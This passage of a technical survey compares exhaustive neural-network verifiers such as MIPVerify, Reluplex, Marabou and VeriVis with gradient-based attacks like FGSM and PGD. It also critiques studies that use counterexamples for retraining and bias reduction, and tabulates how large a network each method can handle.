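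The benchmark also provides a rare check of how well results for exact arithmetic hold in a real program. It includes networks from the annual competition for neural network verifiers, with 208 properties for which those verifiers had found counterexamples. Manino and colleagues ran the counterexamples through the C code and reproduced a violation for all but two of the properties. They could not check the 125 properties labeled safe in a comparable way, so they had to rely on the verifiers' results.

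## Verifiers and gradient-based attacks run on the same networks

Since 2017, several groups have run gradient-based attacks and exhaustive methods on the same networks to see how much the attacks miss. In one experiment, an attack came within 12% of the best possible result. In another, an exhaustive search found up to 64.8 times as many errors as the attack. The results differ so much mainly because the groups measured different things, but several groups also used weaker attacks than they could have.

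### Three meanings of coverage

The coverage of a search method can mean any of the following:

- Seed coverage is the share of seed inputs for which the method finds any counterexample, out of all those that have one.
- Closeness is how near the smallest counterexample it finds is to the smallest one that exists.
- Pattern coverage is the share of all the counterexamples that it finds.

The two-feature toy network has three counterexamples at ±2%: (−2, 1), (−1, 2) and (−2, 2). At the seed input, the wrong class's score increases relative to the correct class's when x₁ falls and x₂ rises, so a single FGSM step of 2% lands on (−2, 2). This gives full seed coverage because there is only one seed input, but FGSM misses the other two patterns, and rerunning it returns (−2, 2) again. Four runs of FANNet find all three patterns and prove that there are no others.

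How small a pattern is depends on the norm. All three patterns have an L-infinity size of 2, so on the whole-percent grid FGSM's pattern is as small as any by that measure. But its L1 size is 4, compared with 3 for the other two. If the noise can take fractional values, anything above 1.25% on both features causes an error, so FGSM's 2% is 60% larger than necessary.

Checking whether a classifier is robust at a given bound requires high seed coverage, and estimating its noise tolerance requires closeness. Pattern coverage matters for analyses like FANNet's, which use a list of counterexamples to identify weak classes and sensitive features.

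### What PGD misses at a fixed bound

The best evidence on seed coverage comes from an early paper, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran PGD and their own complete verifier, MIPVerify, on the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

MIPVerify turns a network into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output y satisfies

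y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

where a is a switch that must be 0 or 1. Setting a to 0 forces y to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces y to equal x. A neuron whose input cannot change sign within the noise bound needs no switch.

In the toy network at ±1%, the gap g = x₂ − x₁ lies between −2 and 2. The input of h₁ is 5 − g, which is always positive, so only h₂ needs a switch. The solver first lets the switch take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem much easier. The inequalities then limit h₂ to at most 0.5g + 1, which exceeds h₁ only if g is above 2.67. No allowed noise reaches that, so the network is robust at ±1%, and the solver doesn't need to branch, which would mean trying the two settings of the switch separately. Many real cases don't need branching either, including over 95% of the images on one MNIST network.

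The table shows how many images the network classified correctly without noise but misclassified with it. Each test set has 10,000 images, so the counts follow from the published percentages. The bound is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. MIPVerify had a solving time limit of 20 minutes per image.

| Network | Bound | Found by MIPVerify | Found by PGD | Missed by PGD | Undecided | Mean time |
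|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.1 | 249 | 222 | 27 | 0 | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.2 | 645 | 531 | 114 | 0 | 7.3 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 1,439 | 1,130 | 309 | 0 | 5.1 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.4 | 2,285 | 1,309 | 976 | 0 | 5.1 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.1 | 154 | 143 | 11 | 1 | 46 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 1,296 | 854 | 442 | 7 | 99 s |
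| MNIST, small convolutional, trained on PGD examples | 0.1 | 325 | 314 | 11 | 300 | 136 s |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 200, trained on PGD examples | 0.1 | 572 | 501 | 71 | 0 | 3.7 s |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 500 | 0.1 | 1,018 | 733 | 285 | 1,645 | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 1,070 | 909 | 161 | 36 | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 436 | 359 | 77 | 31 | 15 s |

MIPVerify found a counterexample for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for 11 to 976 more images, depending on the test. PGD succeeded on 57% to 97% of the images for which MIPVerify found counterexamples. The true percentage could be lower in tests with undecided images, because some of those images may also have counterexamples.

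Most of the images PGD missed had a smallest counterexample close to the bound. In such cases, usually only a few starting points lead to an error. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could therefore train a network so that its counterexamples lie just inside the bound, and it would look robust when tested with PGD but would not be.

The comparison may understate PGD's performance. The analysis of the misses used one random start per image, and if the main counts did too, restarts would probably have found some of the missing cases. A run of 100 steps on the small convolutional network takes about 200 million multiplications, so a computer could do dozens of restarts in the few seconds MIPVerify took per image.

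MIPVerify's short times also depend on how the networks were trained. The developers had trained all of them, except the two trained on PGD examples, to have a low provable limit on their worst-case loss, which tends to make verification easier. In the small convolutional network trained for a low limit, an average of 121 of the 4,804 neurons could change sign within a bound of 0.1, and MIPVerify reached a verdict on every image. In the version trained on PGD examples, the average was 546 at the same bound, and verification took 39 times as long and left 300 images undecided.

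A complete verifier can find fewer errors than an attack if it runs out of time. MIPVerify normally used the commercial solver Gurobi. With the free solver GLPK, it found counterexamples for 161 images on the first network in the table, while PGD found 222.

Rounding can undermine MIPVerify's proofs too, as Szász and colleagues showed with detectors planted in that same network.

### How close an attack comes to the smallest noise

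A result from the same year favors attacks. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, tested an attack that Carlini and Wagner had published the year before. Unlike PGD, it has no fixed noise bound. It looks for the smallest noise that produces a chosen wrong class by minimizing

d(x, x′) + c · g(x′)

where d is the size of the noise and g is how far the chosen class is from having the highest score. Once that class wins, g is zero and only the size of the noise still counts.

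To find the true minimum, the researchers started from the attack's result and used Reluplex in a binary search. On the toy network with continuous noise, an attack that found noise of 2% would give a starting range of 0 to 2. There would be no counterexample within 1%, so the minimum must be between 1 and 2. There would be one within 1.5%, which narrows the range to between 1 and 1.5. After 11 of these checks, the range around 1.25 would be narrower than 0.001, the precision that Carlini and colleagues used.

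They chose ten MNIST images and nine wrong classes for each, which made 90 searches per setting. The network had three layers of 24 neurons, and they also tested a version trained on PGD examples:

| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Attack's average noise | Proven minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Trained on PGD examples | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
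| Standard | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Trained on PGD examples | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues set aside the standard network's L1 result because so few searches finished. They took the other results as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But fewer than half of the standard network's L-infinity searches finished, and the gap may be larger in the ones that didn't. The paper also gives a gap of 6% across all 90 searches, but that figure uses the smallest noise found before time ran out, so the true gap is at least 6%.

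Some misses were much larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, and for an image of the digit 9 it was 21% to 47% below, depending on the target class. The gradient at first led away from the best counterexample. Starting the attack slightly toward that counterexample fixed the problem, but this requires knowing where the counterexample is. Random starting steps did not help much, so restarts might not have narrowed PGD's gap by much in the MIPVerify tests.

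The two 2017 results are compatible. Suppose an attack always needs 12% more noise than the true minimum. At a bound of 0.1, it will miss every image whose minimum lies between about 0.089 and 0.1, and PGD tended to miss the images in that range. So an attack can estimate the noise tolerance of a single image quite well and still misjudge many images at a fixed bound. This comparison is approximate because the two results came from different attacks and networks.

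An attack gives an upper limit on the smallest harmful noise, and an incomplete verifier gives a lower limit. On small MNIST networks similar to Carlini and colleagues', Tjeng and colleagues found that the best guaranteed lower limit could be less than half the true minimum. For networks like these, the attack gave the better estimate, although only the lower limit guarantees that smaller noise is harmless. An attack alone doesn't show how far its result is from the true minimum, so the verifier described in *E-Globe* (2026) narrows the range from both sides.

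For large networks there is usually no proven minimum to compare with. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks with the best result that any of them found for each image. Their score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the network's accuracy without noise, and ε₀ is the noise at which the best attacks have fooled it on every image. A is the area under the curve of accuracy against noise for the attack being scored, and A* is the same area for the best results combined. Suppose the network classifies two images correctly, and the smallest noise that any attack finds is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. An attack that needs 2 and 3 has an area of 2.5, compared with 2 for the best results, and ε₀ is 3. Its score is (3 − 2.5)/(3 − 2) = 0.5.

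If noise of 0.5 would also fool the network on the first image but every attack missed it, the score would still be 0.5. A perfect score therefore means only that no other attack did better. The benchmark is useful for finding faults in attack code. Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack gave clearly different results, so an attack that finds nothing may have a bug.

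If noise means changing a few pixels by any amount, the exact minimum number of changed pixels that causes a misclassification is now available for some image networks. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a verifier that proves an image safe for a given number of changed pixels. In its published examples, an exact search then finds a counterexample with one more changed pixel, and running the network on the altered image confirms it. Results like these would make good tests for attacks.

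### VeriVis: 64.8 times as many violations

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) made the boldest claim against gradient methods. Its tool, VeriVis, checks whether rotating, blurring, brightening or otherwise transforming a whole image changes the output of an image classifier or a self-driving model. It tries every possible version of the transformed image.

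This is feasible because digital images are made of whole numbers. A rotation angle can take infinitely many values, but each pixel has to end up at a whole-number position. As the angle grows, a pixel stays in one position for a while and then jumps to the next. Between two jumps, every angle produces exactly the same image, so one test covers them all. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, there are at most 95,496 cases to test. (This assumes that the rotation moves whole pixels rather than blending neighboring ones.)

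Brightness changes are much simpler to check. They add the same amount to every pixel, and pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so only whole-number amounts matter. VeriVis tested 200 values to cover changes of up to 100 in either direction. On VGG-19, a large image classifier, this took 5 seconds per image, compared with 12 minutes for rotation and 31 minutes for shear, which slants the image.

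Pei and colleagues compared VeriVis with PGD, a gradient-based method, on brightness changes only. They ran both over the same range of brightness values and counted the violations each found. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many as PGD.

That number mostly reflects how many violating patterns each method finds per image. Depending on the network, VeriVis found an average of 22 to 90 brightness violations per image, so where the ratio was 64.8, the gradient method must have found an average of at most 1.4. A gradient run normally stops at one counterexample, so it will find fewer violations than a method that lists them all. Pei and colleagues conclude that gradient methods often miss many violations, which is true of individual brightness values. But the ratio doesn't show how often PGD found no violation for an image that had one, which is more important.

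The test is also an odd one for a gradient method, because there is only a single number to vary and 200 values to try, so trying them all is clearly better. The result is weak evidence about noise that changes each pixel separately, where there are too many patterns to try.

VeriVis needs only a network's outputs, so Pei and colleagues could also use it on commercial services from Google, Amazon and others, which do not reveal their gradients. It can also prove that an image has no violations. They report proving this for an average of 31.7% of 100,000 test images on one classifier, but for transformations with only three or four possible versions of each image.

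### Attacks on pairs of networks

Two later comparisons, from a group that uses verifiers to choose among trained networks, found that attacks missed a lot. But neither tested ordinary misclassification by a single network.

Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, looked for noise that makes two networks misclassify the same image at once. They wanted to build ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, from networks that rarely fail together. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten on Fashion-MNIST, each with a hidden layer of 30 neurons. Ten networks form 45 pairs, and each pair faced 200 images at six noise bounds, which makes 54,000 searches per dataset. The number that found a shared error was:

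| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack 1 | 1,333 | 17,190 |
| Gradient attack 2 | 3,886 | 21,245 |
| Gradient attack 3 | 5,574 | 22,129 |
| Marabou | 16,826 | 33,152 |

The best attack found a third of the cases that Marabou found on MNIST and two-thirds on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, both methods typically took a few seconds per search, although about 1% of Marabou's searches on pairs timed out.

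The group adapted these attacks itself from FGSM and its iterative version, and fooling two networks with the same noise is harder than fooling one. A stronger attack could have closed some of the gap. One step of an attack on two networks this small takes well under a million multiplications, so the group could have restarted the attack a great many times.

Amir and colleagues scored each network by how rarely it shared errors with the others in its ensemble, with 100% meaning never. Marabou's results gave the two MNIST ensembles average scores of 55% and 77%. The best attack missed some shared errors, so its scores were much too high, at 83% and 93%, but they ranked the two ensembles in the same order.

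The second comparison is in Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*. Here the group trained 16 networks for each task and measured the largest disagreement between the outputs of each pair over a whole region of inputs. They then discarded the networks that disagreed most with the rest, on the theory that good networks tend to agree. The tasks were to balance a pole on a cart (Cartpole), drive a car out of a valley (Mountain Car) and control internet traffic (Aurora, with short and long training). The table shows how often an attack found the same largest disagreement as the verifier, out of 120 pairs:

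| Task | Attack | Same result | Smaller disagreement | Attack failed | Rules that kept a poor network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, short training | FGSM | 70 | 50 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Aurora, short training | PGD | 104 | 16 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Aurora, long training | FGSM | 111 | 9 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Mountain Car | Constrained PGD | 38 | 35 | 47 | 3 of 3 |
| Cartpole | Constrained PGD | 56 | 61 | 3 | 3 of 3 |

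The last column refers to three rules for deciding which networks to discard. With the verifier's results, every rule left only good networks.

PGD did well on Aurora, where the only constraint was the range of the inputs. It did badly on the other two tasks, which also required both networks' outputs to have the same sign. A verifier can treat this condition as another inequality, but gradient methods have no natural way to enforce a condition on the outputs, so Amir and colleagues added a penalty for breaking it.

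The paper argues that verification is crucial for this purpose, but its experiments don't rule out that a better attack would be enough. The published algorithms run once from a single starting point, and the suggested point is the center of the region. Testing 1,000 random inputs instead of running an attack also didn't remove poor networks on Mountain Car or on Aurora with short training.

### Running an attack first

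Attacks and verifiers work well together, because an attack quickly settles seed inputs that have an easy counterexample, and a verifier can deal with the rest. Carlini and colleagues used an attack's result as the starting point for Reluplex because a smaller initial range meant fewer slow queries. For testing a classifier at a fixed bound, a sensible order is:

1. Run an attack on every seed input. Any counterexample it finds is final.
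2. Run a fast, incomplete verifier on the remaining inputs. Any proof it finds is final too.
3. Run a complete verifier on whatever is left.

Tjeng and colleagues recommend complete verifiers for these leftover cases, which can be few. The small convolutional MNIST network misclassified 189 of the 10,000 images without noise. At a bound of 0.1, PGD found counterexamples for another 222, and an earlier incomplete method had proved 9,418 robust. That leaves 171 images for the complete verifier, of which 27 have counterexamples and 144 are robust. At a bound of 0.4, the same steps would leave 2,327.

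At the smaller bound, the incomplete verifier saves far more work than the attack, because most images are robust and an attack cannot prove robustness. The attack is more useful for fragile networks and large bounds.

An attack can also help a verifier during a branch-and-bound search. On the one-feature toy network, FGSM and PGD both failed from the seed value of 100. If a verifier splits the range at 99, an attack that starts in the middle of the lower piece moves straight down to the error at 97. Each split gives the attack a new starting point and a smaller region, with fewer places where the gradient points away from an error.

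*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a search that first explores the pieces of the problem most likely to contain a counterexample. If there is none, the search must still check every piece to get a proof, so this ordering mainly helps with networks that are not robust. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) addresses a related problem, finding the input features that a decision depends on. Its method runs attacks in a restricted part of the input space to find changes of class quickly, and reuses earlier branches of the verifier's search.

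Some tools let the user choose between attacks and verifiers. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a tool that trains a network on data from a physical system and then searches for inputs that lead the network into a forbidden state. It can use FGSM, PGD and other attacks, or verifiers such as Reluplex. The network only approximates the system, so a proof about the network would not show that the system is safe. An attack's lack of guarantees is therefore less of a drawback here.

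### The missing attack on the leukemia classifier

In the 2019 FANNet paper, Naseer and colleagues mention the rise of adversarial attacks as a reason to study noise tolerance, but they report no gradient-based attack on their own network. Their later published comparisons include exhaustive testing and other verifiers.

The leukemia network would be good for measuring an attack's seed coverage, because Naseer and colleagues have already established which 8 of the 32 test inputs have a counterexample at ±40% noise. An attack would only need to follow the gradient with respect to the noise percentages instead of the normalized values.

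FGSM would also fit the whole-percent grid without rounding, because it normally ends at a corner of the grid. Five genes give only 32 corners, so a program could test every corner for all 32 inputs with 1,024 runs of the network, or about 164,000 multiplications. If the eight fragile inputs all failed at a corner, this test would have found them all almost instantly, but proving that the other 24 were robust would still have required model checking.

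## Using the counterexamples to retrain the network

A developer who has found noise that causes errors can add the noisy inputs to the training data, with their correct labels, and train the network again. A December 2025 paper by Spiegelman, Amir and Katz uses a verifier to collect up to ten such inputs for each labeled image. Naseer's group instead uses counterexamples to decide how much new training data each class needs. Both methods helped in some tests but not in others. The second method also relies on incomplete lists of counterexamples, which can mislead developers about which classes and features are fragile.

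### What a collection adds to a single counterexample

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) describes the basic loop for image networks: generate synthetic images that the network misclassifies, add them to the training set and retrain. The argument is that these images contain something the network has not yet learned, which may not be true of altered copies of the training images. The method also records the details of each counterexample in an "error table". If most of the failures in a table involve, say, a car in the same part of the picture, the developer learns what kind of data is missing, which a single misclassified picture would not show.

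The counterexamples in the table depend on the search method. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit that implements this loop, offers "passive" methods, which suit collecting varied counterexamples, and "active" ones, which efficiently find counterexamples that resemble each other.

Engineers who train controllers also use counterexamples in this way. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes an alternative, certified training, which covers the whole input region instead of individual points. This method divides the region into pieces, trains the network to improve the verifier's bound on each piece, and splits the pieces further during training. The resulting networks can be much easier to verify, and the developer can still add counterexamples to the training.

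### Ten extra examples for every label

In *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025) wanted to reduce the labeling needed for active learning. In this method, a network starts with a few labeled inputs. In each round, a program selects more inputs, a person labels them, and the network trains again on everything labeled so far. Noisy copies of a labeled image can reuse its label, so they add training data without more labeling.

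For each selected image, the verifier Marabou looks for noise that changes the network's prediction. When it finds a counterexample, the next query excludes a small region around it. For instance, if the counterexample's first pixel is 0.5, the next one's first pixel must be below 0.4999 or above 0.5001. If Marabou finds nothing, the program raises the noise bound slightly and tries again. Each query had a 30-minute limit.

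The networks were small, with one hidden layer of 32 neurons for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10. Each experiment ran for 20 rounds, with 50 new labels per round on the first two datasets and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. The results are averages over five repetitions. For comparison, the researchers generated up to ten examples per image with FGSM, using noise sizes from 0.05 to 0.1.

They tested three existing ways to select images. BADGE picks images that would change the network strongly and in different directions. DFAL picks images that an attack called DeepFool can push into another class with little noise, and adds the attack's own example to the training data. The third picks at random. The table shows test accuracy averaged over the rounds, calculated from the area under the published learning curves:

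| Selection | Extra examples per image | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADGE | none | 82.5% | 72.9% | 37.2% |
| BADGE | 10 from FGSM | 87.1% | 77.3% | 36.4% |
| BADGE | 10 from Marabou | 87.4% | 78.1% | 38.2% |
| DFAL | none | 83.6% | 71.6% | 36.6% |
| DFAL | 1 from DeepFool | 85.5% | 75.3% | 37.7% |
| DFAL | 1 from DeepFool, 9 from FGSM | 87.2% | 76.8% | 36.6% |
| DFAL | 1 from DeepFool, 9 from Marabou | 86.8% | 76.3% | 37.7% |
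| Random | none | 80.8% | 72.0% | 37.1% |
| Random | 10 from FGSM | 85.2% | 75.8% | 37.0% |
| Random | 10 from Marabou | 84.1% | 76.4% | 38.8% |

The DFAL rows give the most direct evidence of how much a collection of examples adds over a single one. The first example raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 3.7 percentage points. Nine more from Marabou added 1.3 points on MNIST, 0.9 on Fashion-MNIST and nothing on CIFAR-10.

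Spiegelman and colleagues also propose their own selection method, FVAAL, which picks the images that FGSM can push into another class with the least noise and then adds Marabou's examples. It came third on each dataset.

The abstract claims that examples from the verifier contribute "substantially more" than those from gradient-based attacks. They did not on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where Marabou did better in three of the six comparisons, FGSM did better in the other three, and the average difference is close to zero. On CIFAR-10, Marabou's examples were better every time, by 1.0 to 1.8 points, while FGSM's examples either made no difference or reduced accuracy.

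The CIFAR-10 advantage may come from smaller noise rather than from verification. With BADGE and random selection, Marabou started from a noise bound of 0.01, while FGSM's noise was at least five times as large. FGSM at 0.01 might have worked just as well. A comparison with ten copies with random noise would also have shown whether the extra images need to be adversarial.

Many of the CIFAR-10 examples were probably not counterexamples in the usual sense either. Marabou searches for noise that changes the network's *current* prediction to its second-ranked class. These networks misclassified more than 60% of the test images, so the current prediction was often already wrong, and the noise may sometimes have corrected it.

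Verification also takes far more computation than FGSM, which needs one gradient per image. One CIFAR-10 experiment could require 200,000 examples from Marabou. The paper gives no running times.

The experiments measured the retrained networks' accuracy on ordinary test images, but not whether they had become more robust. The 2017 results of Carlini and colleagues suggest that training on attack examples can increase robustness.

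### Were the verifier's examples more diverse?

Spiegelman and colleagues suspect that Marabou's examples worked better because they were more diverse. There is good reason to expect this, because FGSM always moves a given image in the same direction. Its ten examples therefore lie on one line (apart from any clipping of pixel values), while a verifier can return noise in any direction.

But the exclusion rule guarantees very little diversity, because two examples can differ by just over 0.0001 in one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so the two examples could become identical when saved in that format. Any larger difference depends on which examples the solver happens to find.

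To measure diversity, the researchers took 50 images from the last round and collected all the adversarial examples made from them. They computed the distance between every pair, using the values in the network's last hidden layer. In all nine comparisons, the average distance was 17% to 48% larger for Marabou than for FGSM.

This mostly measures something else. Fifty images with ten examples each give 124,750 pairs, and only 2,250 of them, or 1.8%, compare two examples made from the same image. The rest compare examples from different images, which would be far apart even if all ten examples for each image were identical. (The table's caption mentions 50 adversarial examples per method. If that means one per image, no pair came from the same image.)

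The distances also come from different networks, because a separate network was trained for each method. Doubling all the values in a ReLU network's hidden layer and halving the weights that follow would leave its predictions unchanged but double every distance. A fairer test would use one fixed network and compare only examples made from the same image.

Greater diversity by this measure did not reliably go with higher accuracy. On MNIST, the diversity gap between Marabou's and FGSM's examples was largest under random selection, where Marabou's average distance was 38% larger. Marabou's examples also did worst relative to FGSM's under random selection, with average accuracy 1.1 points lower.

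### UnbiasedNets: new data for the fragile class

Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues (2023), in *UnbiasedNets*, tried to reduce robustness bias by changing the training data. They did not add the counterexamples themselves. Their method has seven steps:

1. Add noise to the test inputs and collect counterexamples, with a model checker or an attack such as FGSM.
2. Find the lowest and highest value of each feature in each class, and widen this range by the network's noise tolerance.
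3. Where the ranges of two classes overlap, remove the overlap. If a feature runs from 2 to 8 in one class and from 7 to 10 in another, the new ranges are 2 to 7 and 8 to 10.
4. Narrow the ranges of the features whose values cluster most tightly, to leave out unusual values.
5. Create synthetic inputs by drawing random values from these ranges, with more inputs for classes that noise affects more.
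6. Group similar inputs within each class and keep one from each group.
7. Check that the features of the synthetic inputs are correlated in roughly the same way as in the real data. If not, generate new ones.

The third and fifth steps are questionable. The third removes the values that two classes share, which are often the ones near the boundary where noise causes errors. The fifth sets the number of new inputs by dividing each class's error percentage by that of the most robust class, but this division is impossible if the most robust class has no errors. In FANNet's original list for the leukemia classifier, every error misclassified AML as ALL, so ALL had no errors.

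To measure bias, the researchers first divide the number of misclassified inputs in each class by the number of correctly classified ones. The bias is the largest difference between one class's ratio and the average ratio of the other classes. If noise causes errors on 2 of 10 inputs in one class and 1 of 20 in another, the ratios are 2/8 = 0.25 and 1/19 ≈ 0.05, so the bias is about 0.20. A bias of zero means that noise affects the classes equally.

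They tested the method on the leukemia data and on the Iris data, which has equal numbers of three flower species. The Iris network had two hidden layers of 15 neurons. nuXmv searched for noise of 1% to 40%, with five minutes per input. The researchers repeated each method ten times and compared it with four standard ways of balancing a dataset. The table gives the average bias and its standard deviation:

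| Training data | Leukemia | Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.223 | 0.473 |
| Some inputs deleted at random | 0.171 ± 0.07 | 0.504 ± 0.11 |
| Some inputs duplicated at random | 0.221 ± 0.07 | 0.806 ± 0.36 |
| SMOTE (new inputs similar to existing ones) | 0.145 ± 0.08 | 0.771 ± 0.72 |
| ADASYN (a variant of SMOTE) | 0.243 ± 0.06 | not suitable |
| UnbiasedNets | 0.124 ± 0.05 | 0.491 ± 0.15 |

On the leukemia data, the bias fell by almost half. But with only ten runs each, the difference between UnbiasedNets and SMOTE could easily be due to chance. The test set is also tiny. If the ratios count test inputs, misclassifying 3 of the 14 AML inputs instead of 2 would raise the AML ratio by about 0.1, as much as the whole improvement.

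On the Iris data, the bias rose slightly. Naseer and colleagues still present this as a success because the other methods did worse. But duplication and SMOTE need classes of unequal size, so the researchers first deleted half of the Iris data to make the classes unequal. Those methods therefore started with less data and an imbalance that the original dataset did not have.

The researchers also tested the two main parts of their method, deleting similar inputs and adding synthetic ones, separately on the leukemia data. Deletion alone reduced the bias most, and adding synthetic inputs alone reduced it slightly more than the full method did. They prefer the combination because deletion leaves less data to learn from. That is a reasonable concern with 38 training samples, but the experiment gives no evidence that combining the parts helps.

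The method failed on MNIST. The bias was 0.84 for a network with 98.78% test accuracy, but the same digit can appear in so many positions and shapes that the range of each pixel was too wide to produce realistic images.

Training directly on counterexamples might not reduce the bias either. *UnbiasedNets* cites a 2021 study in which adversarial training (training on attack examples) increased the differences between classes.

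### Why a partial list can mislead

UnbiasedNets depends on the counterexamples correctly showing which class is fragile. Running nuXmv for five minutes per input finds only some of the counterexamples, and those it finds are not a random sample.

*Uniform Solution Sampling Using a Constraint Solver As an Oracle* (2012) explains that SAT solvers use shortcuts that strongly favor some solutions, and that randomizing the solver's choices doesn't fix this. For example, the formula "a or b" has three solutions. A solver might pick one variable at random and set it by a coin flip. If that variable is true, the solver flips a coin for the other, but if it is false, the other must be true. The solution in which both are true then appears 25% of the time and each of the others 37.5%, although a fair sample would give a third each.

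Stopping the search early can greatly distort the sensitivity estimates. At ±3%, the two-feature toy network has ten counterexamples. Their average noise is −2% on x₁ and +2% on x₂, so the two features are equally sensitive. A solver that starts with the lowest noise on x₁ and works upward on x₂ would first find (−3, 0), (−3, 1), (−3, 2) and (−3, 3), which average −3% on x₁ and +1.5% on x₂. If the search stopped there, x₁ would seem twice as sensitive as x₂.

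A time limit causes a similar problem when comparing classes, because the number of counterexamples found in five minutes depends on the solver's speed as well as the network's fragility. FANNet also reuses patterns across inputs, so if the totals include only newly found patterns, inputs checked later will seem more robust than they are.

In one case, a list of counterexamples and a full calculation seem to disagree. For *UnbiasedNets*, the researchers also trained leukemia networks after deleting ALL samples until the classes were equal, and AML inputs still accounted for most of the errors they collected. The Storm results for Naseer and Shafique's balanced networks, which cover the whole noise grid, showed the opposite, with ALL more fragile at larger noise. Naseer uses both results in the dissertation to argue that equal numbers do not remove the bias, but doesn't mention that the bias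 runs in opposite directions. The networks were different, and the noise bounds may have been too, so this doesn't prove that the list was misleading. Running Storm on the *UnbiasedNets* networks would settle the question.

The group's formal definitions of bias don't help here. In the 2019 paper by Naseer and colleagues, a network is biased if some noise changes the class of one input but not of another, which is true of almost any network. The definition in *UnbiasedNets* requires *all* noise within the bounds to cause errors in one class. No network meets this definition, because the bounds include zero noise, which cannot change the class.

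### Uniform samples and full counts

A complete list of counterexamples would remove the problem, but *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) notes that a growing set of blocking constraints uses more memory and slows the solver.

A uniform sample, in which every counterexample is equally likely to appear, is usually enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, a uniform sample of 738 counterexamples would estimate the share of all counterexamples with positive noise on a given gene to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. If none of the 738 had positive noise on that gene, the share would very probably be below about 0.4%. A biased list doesn't provide such bounds, whatever its length, unless it is complete or nearly complete.

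For the leukemia network, it is easy to get a uniform sample by drawing random patterns from the noise grid, running the network on each and keeping the ones that cause errors. Storm found a failure rate of roughly 2% for vulnerable inputs at ±20% noise. At that rate, sampling takes about 37,000 runs, or 6 million multiplications, which a computer can do almost instantly.

If only one pattern in ten million caused an error, the same sample would take about 7 billion runs, so a solver designed for sampling could be worthwhile. *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* (2014) describes a method that returns solutions almost uniformly, with a limit on its chance of failure. According to the paper, restarting a solver from random seeds gives weak guarantees of uniformity or none. The method works on logical formulas with yes-or-no variables, so a developer would first have to translate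 the network and the noise grid into that form.

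## How large a network each method can handle

Exhaustive methods have settled questions about networks with as few as 160 parameters and as many as 138 million. Parameter count explains little of the difference in how much computation they need. That depends more on how many inputs vary, how many neurons the noise can switch on or off, how the developers trained the network, and whether one counterexample is enough.

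### Published sizes and times

The table shows one of the largest published cases for each method. "Region" means that the inputs range over a whole safety property of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with no seed input. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Method | Result | Network | Noisy inputs | Noise bound | Time | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANNet | Proof, or counterexamples one at a time | 622 parameters | 4 | ±10% | 87,800 s per proof | Yes, on the grid |
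| FANNet+ | Proof, or counterexamples one at a time | 622 parameters | 4 | ±10% | 15 s per proof | Yes, on the grid |
| FANNet+ with random segments | One counterexample or no answer | 13,305 parameters | 5 | Region | Up to 2 h | Counterexamples only |
| Storm | Probability | 160 parameters | 5 | ±20% | – | Yes, on the grid |
| QuanDA | Probability | 13,305 parameters | 5 | Region | 4.5 min per repetition | No |
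| Exact violation counter | Count | 13,305 parameters | 5 | Region | 4 h 35 min to 12 h 21 min | Yes |
| CountingProVe | Limits on the violation rate | 13,305 parameters | 5 | Region | About 4 h | No, limits hold with high probability |
| NPAQ | Approximate count | 51,410 parameters, binarized | 100 | 5 flipped pixels | Up to 24 h | No |
| PV | Limits on a probability | 13,305 parameters | 5 | Region | 1 h | Limits are certain |
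| BaB-prob | Whether a probability is at least 95% | 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 3,072 | Small Gaussian noise | Up to 2 min | No, statistical |
| Henzinger and colleagues' checker | Proof or one counterexample | 52,650 parameters, 6-bit | 784 | 4 steps per pixel | – | Yes |
| MIPVerify | Proof or one counterexample | Residual network for CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 15 s on average | Yes, apart from rounding |
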